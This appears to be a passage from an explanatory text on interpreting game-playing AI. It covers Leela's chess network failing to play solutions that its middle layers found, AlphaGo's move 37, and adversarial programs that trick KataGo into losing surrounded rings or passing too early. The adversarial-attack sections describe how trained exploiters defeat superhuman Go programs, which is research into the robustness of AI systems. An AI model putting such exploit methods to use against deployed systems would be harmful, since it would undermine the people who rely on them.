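A forgotten puzzle is one that the network solves at an earlier layer but not in its final output. The full network solved 88.6 percent of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and the published figures imply that it had forgotten roughly 450 of the others. To collect more, Sandmann and colleagues applied Jenner and colleagues' filters but selected forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved. They also required the network to find each of the solver's later moves with a probability above 50 percent after the correct first move.

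The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6 percent of these puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the puzzles. The network itself usually plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

The signs of look-ahead remain. The third move's square has an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and the link in layer 12 still matters. The probe predicts the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Patching results met the researchers' threshold for look-ahead in 85.9 percent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles where they could run the test.

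Leela's network also estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimates for two positions, one after the correct move and one after the move it ranked highest. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, its estimate of the player's chance of winning was higher after the correct move.

This comparison helps the network by putting each move on the board first, so it doesn't show that the network had already identified the right move when it chose another. In the puzzle position itself, the network's average estimate of the chance of winning was only 21.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent in solved puzzles. After the correct move, the estimate rose to 75.6 percent. Fluri and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency in Leela, whose evaluation changed after its own recommended move.

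### A preference for safety?

Training would have favored the correct move in the forgotten puzzles if these positions had come up, although they probably never did. The network learns to match how often a search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the correct move, which was also the most visited move in 99.4 percent of puzzles. When the final output prefers a quiet move in these positions, it therefore departs from the search the network was trained to match.

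The second-to-last layer was closer to this target than the final output in 77.5 percent of forgotten puzzles but only 7.3 percent of solved ones. So the last layer usually improves the choice but worsens it in a minority of positions.

To find out what changes in the late layers, the researchers used measures from the handwritten evaluation of an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of a player's king. For each layer and each measure c, they calculated the expected change from playing that layer's moves:

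Δc = Σ_m π(m) · (c after m − c before m)

π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers favored moves that threaten the opponent's pieces and expose the opponent's king. Later layers shifted toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then tried to reverse the shift by adding the same list of numbers to the activations on every square at layer 13. They chose the numbers to make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen the measure, layer and strength using other puzzles. Of the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network newly solved 519 but no longer solved 129. Adding random numbers helped much less.

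This is good evidence that a bias toward safe moves contributes to the failures. But the change also led the network to solve 34.4 percent of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved, so the result doesn't show that the change only let the network play solutions it had already found. In nearly all forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push toward such moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues tested this and found that it explains part of the effect, but three of their four safety measures worked better than such a push would predict.

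### A mate the network doesn't play

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can mate in two, starting by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The network rates retreating the queen to c8 higher, but that move loses.

| After layer | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

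Nothing about the retreat suggests that the network is trying to mate. If an observer edited the board so that the mate no longer worked, there would be no reason to expect the network's move to change, since it already retreats when the mate is available. An observer using inverse planning would infer that the network either hadn't searched far enough to see the mate or wanted something other than to win.

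Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives a similar result. Black has 41 legal moves, and only the capture on f1 wins. If the network picks its move according to its final probabilities, its score for the goal of winning in this position is about 0.02 out of a possible 3.71. The probabilities after layer 12 would give a score of 2.9.

When Sandmann and colleagues cut the single link from the third move's square to the first move's square, the final probability of the capture fell from 5.8 percent to 1.0 percent. The mating line was therefore present in the network's activations and still influenced the output, but not enough to decide the move.

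The network didn't retreat its queen in order to mate, so it didn't play this move with the intention of mating. It is less clear whether it had a plan. It had apparently worked out the line, and the line influenced its choice, which is all the definition strictly requires. But a line that the agent doesn't follow is better described as an option it considered. If a person calculated a queen sacrifice and then decided against it, we wouldn't say they had been planning to mate.

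Judging this move by behavior alone therefore gives the right answer about the network's intention but the wrong one about its look-ahead. An observer who inferred the network's planning depth from such moves would underestimate it.

### The network or the engine?

All of this treats the network as the agent. In normal use, Leela's network is one component of an engine that also searches. At each position in its search tree, the engine follows the move with the highest value of

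Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The factor c sets how much the search explores. A low P delays the search's first visit to a move but can't prevent it, because the second term grows while the search visits other moves.

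In the puzzle with the capture on f1, the network puts Black's chance of winning at 1.4 percent before the capture and 99.8 percent after it. No other move gets above 0.3 percent. After a single visit to the capture, the search should therefore keep returning to it.

Sandmann and colleagues limited how many positions the engine could examine and measured how often it found the correct first move in forgotten puzzles. They also tested an engine that took P from the second-to-last layer.

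| Positions examined | P from the final output | P from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the engine evaluates only one position, it plays the move the network ranks highest, so the zero in the first row follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles. When it evaluates 2,048 positions, it almost always plays the winning move.

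Whether Leela intends to mate in this puzzle depends on what "Leela" refers to. The network does not, but the engine with a normal search almost certainly does, and its search tree will show the plan. A third possible agent is a program that uses the same parameters as the network, evaluates the position after every legal move, and plays the move with the best result. It would capture on f1 without any further search.

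Each of these is a different policy, and none is the real Leela, so an observer has to decide which one a claim is about before testing it. The choice matters most when the internal and behavioral evidence come from different systems. If an observer probed the network alone and then watched the full engine play, the two kinds of evidence would appear to agree in forgotten puzzles, because the search would have corrected the network's move.

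### Choices or partial calculations?

No middle layer chooses the move in a real game, although describing a puzzle as forgotten suggests that one had decided on the right move. A middle layer's activations are input for the next layer, and the logit lens turns them into move probabilities that the network itself never computes. The activations may represent candidate moves that later layers still have to evaluate.

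The example with the knight on g3 supports this reading. After layer 12, the most probable move is rook to h6, which loses if Black plays it at once but gives mate two moves later. The lens may be showing the third move of the line as if it were a candidate for the first. Sandmann and colleagues instead suggest that the layer ranks the rook move first for positional reasons. The probabilities alone can't show which explanation is right.

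Some solutions in middle layers may also be accidental. The capture on f1 already ranked first after layer 0, at 45.7 percent, when the network had hardly begun to calculate. Early layers rank captures and checks highly, and puzzle solutions are often captures and checks. With so many layers, at least one will sometimes rank the right move first by accident. In this puzzle, the rise from 60 to 88 percent at layer 12 is better evidence of calculation, because the link from the third move operates there.

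Sandmann and colleagues estimated how many solutions depend on look-ahead by cutting links in the network on 2,068 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, patching had revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still favored the correct move. Cutting the link in layer 12 removed that move from first place in 29.9 percent of them, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut all the head's other links instead. When they cut both the layer 12 link and a similar one in layer 13, the figure rose to 44.4 percent. These figures are minimums because information can take other routes through the network. At least a substantial minority of the solutions depend on look-ahead, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the others do.

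It is also unclear whether the late layers express a preference or a belief. "Safety prior", the researchers' term for the bias, could mean that the network gives up winning chances for safety, or that its only goal is to win but it underestimates sacrifices. Either could explain why the network repeatedly declines winning sacrifices.

The low evaluations in forgotten puzzles favor the second reading, since a player who saw the win and preferred safety should still rate the position highly. But Leela's evaluation predicts the result of the game, which depends on the moves it is likely to play. Its average estimate of its chance of winning is 21.6 percent, close to the 23.0 percent calculated from its move probabilities and its evaluations of the resulting positions. A low estimate might therefore reflect a low probability of playing the winning move. In the puzzle with the capture on f1,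 the same calculation gives about 6 percent, but Leela estimated only 1.4 percent, so in that puzzle at least, it also seems to have underrated the line.

Edited positions could help show what the middle layers contain. An experimenter could make a small change elsewhere on the board that prevents the mate after the capture on f1, then apply the logit lens again. If the capture still had a probability of 88 percent after layer 12, that layer was responding to the check or the capture. If the probability fell sharply there but the capture still led after layer 0, the layers in between had responded to the mate.

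## What do a Go program's blunders show about its aims?

Leela's chess network sometimes fails to play a winning move that its middle layers favor. Go programs make a stranger mistake when they let an opponent who loses to most amateurs capture a huge group of their stones, while estimating that they are almost certain to win.

### Capture, life and ladders

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. Neighboring stones of one color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the group and removes it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

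A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in one has no liberties while the other stays open.

In a ladder, the attacker reduces a group to one liberty. The defender adds a stone to get a second liberty, the attacker removes it, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. If one of the defender's stones already stands in the path (a ladder breaker), the group escapes and the attacker is usually in serious trouble. A ladder can last dozens of moves, but neither side has any real choice.

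### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the right edge. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, first found the move odd, then beautiful, and said he had never seen a human play it. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine until he saw this move, and that AlphaGo was surely creative. According to the Future of Life Institute, many commentators suspected that AlphaGo's surprising moves in this game were errors until they turned out to help it.

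AlphaGo played move 37 despite its rarity, so the rarity is no evidence that the program was trying to be original or to surprise Lee. Its policy network had first learned from thousands of expert games, and its search weighed the network's probabilities against evaluations of the resulting positions, much as Leela's engine does. A low probability therefore counted against a move. If the network gave move 37 a probability of 0.01 percent and a rival move 30 percent, the search's bonus for the rival would be 3,000 times as large after equal numbers of visits. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high value in the search to overcome the very low probability that a human would play it.

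Commentators could describe the move's later effects. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* credits it with influence on the center and the upper side, where Lee felt he had to defend, but also reports that it didn't win the game by itself and that one expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterward. AlphaGo's evaluation was different. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis told reporters that the program was confident from the middle of the game, when, as the American Go E-Journal reported, the professional commentators couldn't tell who was leading.

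An explanation given after the game is weak evidence of intent, because the commentator already knows which of the move's effects turned out to matter. To find out whether AlphaGo played there for the sake of the center, an experimenter would have to secure the center for Black in advance and see whether AlphaGo still chose the move. A single game doesn't include that comparison. Agreement from another program is also weak evidence of a specific purpose. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that the later program KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves and then played the same move. This suggests that the move was good, and the aim of winning is enough to explain a good move.

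Numbers recorded during play are better evidence. DeepMind later published commentaries on the games by Fan Hui and two other professionals. The American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reports that they included AlphaGo's assessments made during play. These assessments show how the program rated its position, but not which effect of a move it was aiming for.

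### The ring

A blunder is more informative than a brilliant move in one respect, because it shows that the player either doesn't want to win or doesn't understand the position.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to reliably make KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, blunder. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses both to choose a move. The researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines for each move. They trained a second program, the adversary, from scratch in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. In its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

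The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9 percent of games by getting it to pass too soon. After its last move in each of 250 sampled games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. In fact it was one move away from losing by 86. Passing is reasonable for a player so far ahead, so the fault was in KataGo's estimate of the position. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost every game.

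Another adversary, trained later against the repaired KataGo, builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. Over a hundred moves or more, the adversary encloses the ring from outside, then captures it and wins.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
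| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These results are for the ordinary KataGo, without the repair. With 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary itself ranked at about novice level over 2,300 games on a public server. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on that server, so the trick doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

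For most of a game it loses to the adversary, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures KataGo's ring of stones. In one game the expert analyzed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, and a player with a few months' experience might have found how.

### Indifferent or mistaken?

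KataGo may not have been trying to save the ring, or it may have been trying to win and mistakenly judged that the ring was safe. The moves in these games fit both explanations. An observer who applied inverse planning to the decisive moves, using the correct value of each move, would conclude that KataGo hardly cared about winning.

KataGo's estimates of the outcome suggest that it failed to foresee the capture. If it had foreseen the capture and not cared, it should still have predicted a loss. Such estimates can mislead, as the critic's did in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, but that critic only guided training, whereas KataGo's search uses its estimates to choose moves. The argument is weaker for KataGo without search, which plays directly from the network's move probabilities.

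Another test is to let KataGo search for longer. If saving the ring weren't one of its aims, the extra search shouldn't make it save the ring. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, went back to the last position in each where it could still have won, and had it search for longer from there.

| Visits | Positions, out of 10, where KataGo preferred a winning move |
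|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

Fixed positions matter here because a program that searches more might lose less often over whole games simply by building fewer rings. The sample is only ten hand-picked positions, but it shows a clear tendency for KataGo to defend once its search finds the danger.

Some traps are too deep for KataGo to avoid even with much more search. When the researchers gave it a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five. The fully trained adversary had also learned to set traps that were harder to see coming. When it beat KataGo playing with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 when the earlier version of the adversary beat KataGo at lower visit counts.

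The team also changed the color of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring. This alters the score by at most a point and doesn't affect the best moves or the safety of any group. Yet many versions of KataGo's network, used without search, evaluate the two boards very differently. The misjudgment depends on whether the ring is closed, which shouldn't matter to a player who simply didn't mind losing the stones.

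This is strong evidence that KataGo, which was playing to win, falsely believed the ring was safe. That belief is the only reason it didn't intend to save the ring.

A program can also save its stones without seeing the threat. At one stage of its training, the adversary attacked large groups that were short of liberties. A very early version of KataGo withstood these attacks better than later, stronger versions did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early version understood the positions no better and just made many defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do.

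### Teaching KataGo about rings

If the problem is a false belief, examples might correct it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with rings. Within months, the original adversary hardly ever won. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

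In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. For the first, they had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

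| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

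The defenses helped. The long-ring attack won only 4 percent of games when the program used 4,096 visits. But developing the attack took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to develop the program, and every defense failed against some kind of ring.

Humans see only slight differences between the rings and find them all about equally easy to defend. The networks evidently learned about particular kinds of ring but didn't learn that a closed ring is no safer than any other group. The defended programs judge some rings correctly and others incorrectly, so "It believes that rings are safe" is too simple a description of them.

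The effect of retraining doesn't by itself distinguish a false belief from a missing aim, because in the mazes, more varied training changed the goal the agent learned. The evidence for a false belief in Go comes from the estimates, the longer searches and the edited boards.

The gift attack is harder to interpret. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. The network's input marks moves that this rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the exchange wouldn't benefit KataGo even without the rule, so overlooking the rule can't be the whole explanation.

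### Stones that should not matter

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, used a test like the consistency checks in chess. They took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one of each color, always inside territory that already belonged to a player. They used KataGo with 800 rounds of search to estimate the chance of winning, and counted an added stone as meaningless if it changed that estimate by no more than 10 percentage points. The program under test failed if it played well on the original board but chose a move on the edited board that lowered its estimated chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points, although its original move was still good.

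In one example, Black can capture a valuable group of white stones by playing at E1. After the researchers add two pointless stones far away, KataGo with 50 rounds of search plays at E11 instead, which saves four black stones and lets the white group live.

The table shows how often KataGo could be made to choose a losing move in 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, played against itself.

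| KataGo's rounds of search | Games with a failure, one stone added | Games with a failure, one or two stones added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives 58 percent for losing moves at 50 rounds, but in the detailed results that is the figure for badly wrong evaluations.)

The researchers counted a game as a failure if they found even one edit that worked among the hundreds of thousands of edited positions available for it, so the percentages don't show how often a pointless stone would mislead KataGo. But the errors are real. Three amateur players looked at 100 examples from all the experiments and quickly agreed that 90 percent of the edits were meaningless. They recognized as mistakes all the losing moves by a network without search and 70 percent of those by programs with search.

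Wang and colleagues object that the edited input is unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, which now imply that KataGo has just played a pointless stone. This is a good objection if the aim is to beat KataGo in a real game. It matters less for finding out what KataGo's moves depend on, but it does show that each edit changes both the stones on the board and the record of recent moves.

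Lan and colleagues found that the programs rely too heavily on the latest move in the record. In the example, if the network receives White's earlier move at E3 as the latest one, it finds the capture at E1 without any search. Averaging the network's probabilities over two different orders of the recent moves reduced the one-stone failures from 84 to 58 percent of games. Looking near the opponent's last move is usually sensible in Go, and a program that does so can miss a capture elsewhere even if its aim is to win. The sharp fall in one-stone failures at 50 rounds of search also suggests that the failures are oversights.

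### How Leela Zero reads ladders

KataGo gets the outcome of ladders from a separate piece of code. Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, has to work them out from the board. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examines Leela Zero's network without the search to see how it does this.

Du made 50 pairs of boards on which Black could continue a ladder. The boards in each pair were the same except that one had a ladder breaker. The network typically gave the ladder move a probability of 39.7 percent without the breaker and 3.4 percent with it.

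Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker and patched in activations from the boards with one. The network has 40 layers of 256 channels. Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9 percent of the full effect, measured in log probability, which is enough to lower the ladder move's probability from 39.7 percent to about 6 percent. The next most influential channel produced only 15.7 percent of the effect. So the network relies heavily on one channel to detect a blocked ladder, and changing that channel's activations changes its move.

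Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders, however. When Du moved a black stone so that there was no ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel looked nearly the same. It may only register that a stone lies in a certain direction, with later layers determining whether that matters. Information travels at most two points per layer, and the signal appears about as early as information from the breaker could reach the ladder. A network could evaluate a long ladder in this way without working through its moves, so correct play in ladders is weak evidence of a plan.

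Du's result covers one diagonal direction, although the other three seem to have similar channels. Du used ladders of only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much less well. This is weaker evidence from inside the network than researchers have for chess, where Jenner and colleagues and Cruz traced information about future moves, whereas Du located information about a stone already on the board.

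### Counting around the ring

Wang and colleagues searched KataGo's network for the source of its mistake about rings. They compared its activations on boards that differed only in whether the ring was closed. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on rings. When they moved a stone near a ring that was already broken, these channels showed nothing unusual.

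This links the channels to closed rings, but the researchers compared activations without patching them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the channels may therefore reflect a mistake that arises earlier in the network.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information passes around the ring and the network doesn't detect when that information has returned to where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. A commenter on Du's article recommends investigating eyes instead. A group with many liberties can still die if strong enemy groups surround it, but a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it. A network that repeatedly counted part of an eye around the ring would rate the ring as impossible to kill, which would fit KataGo's near-certainty until just before the capture.
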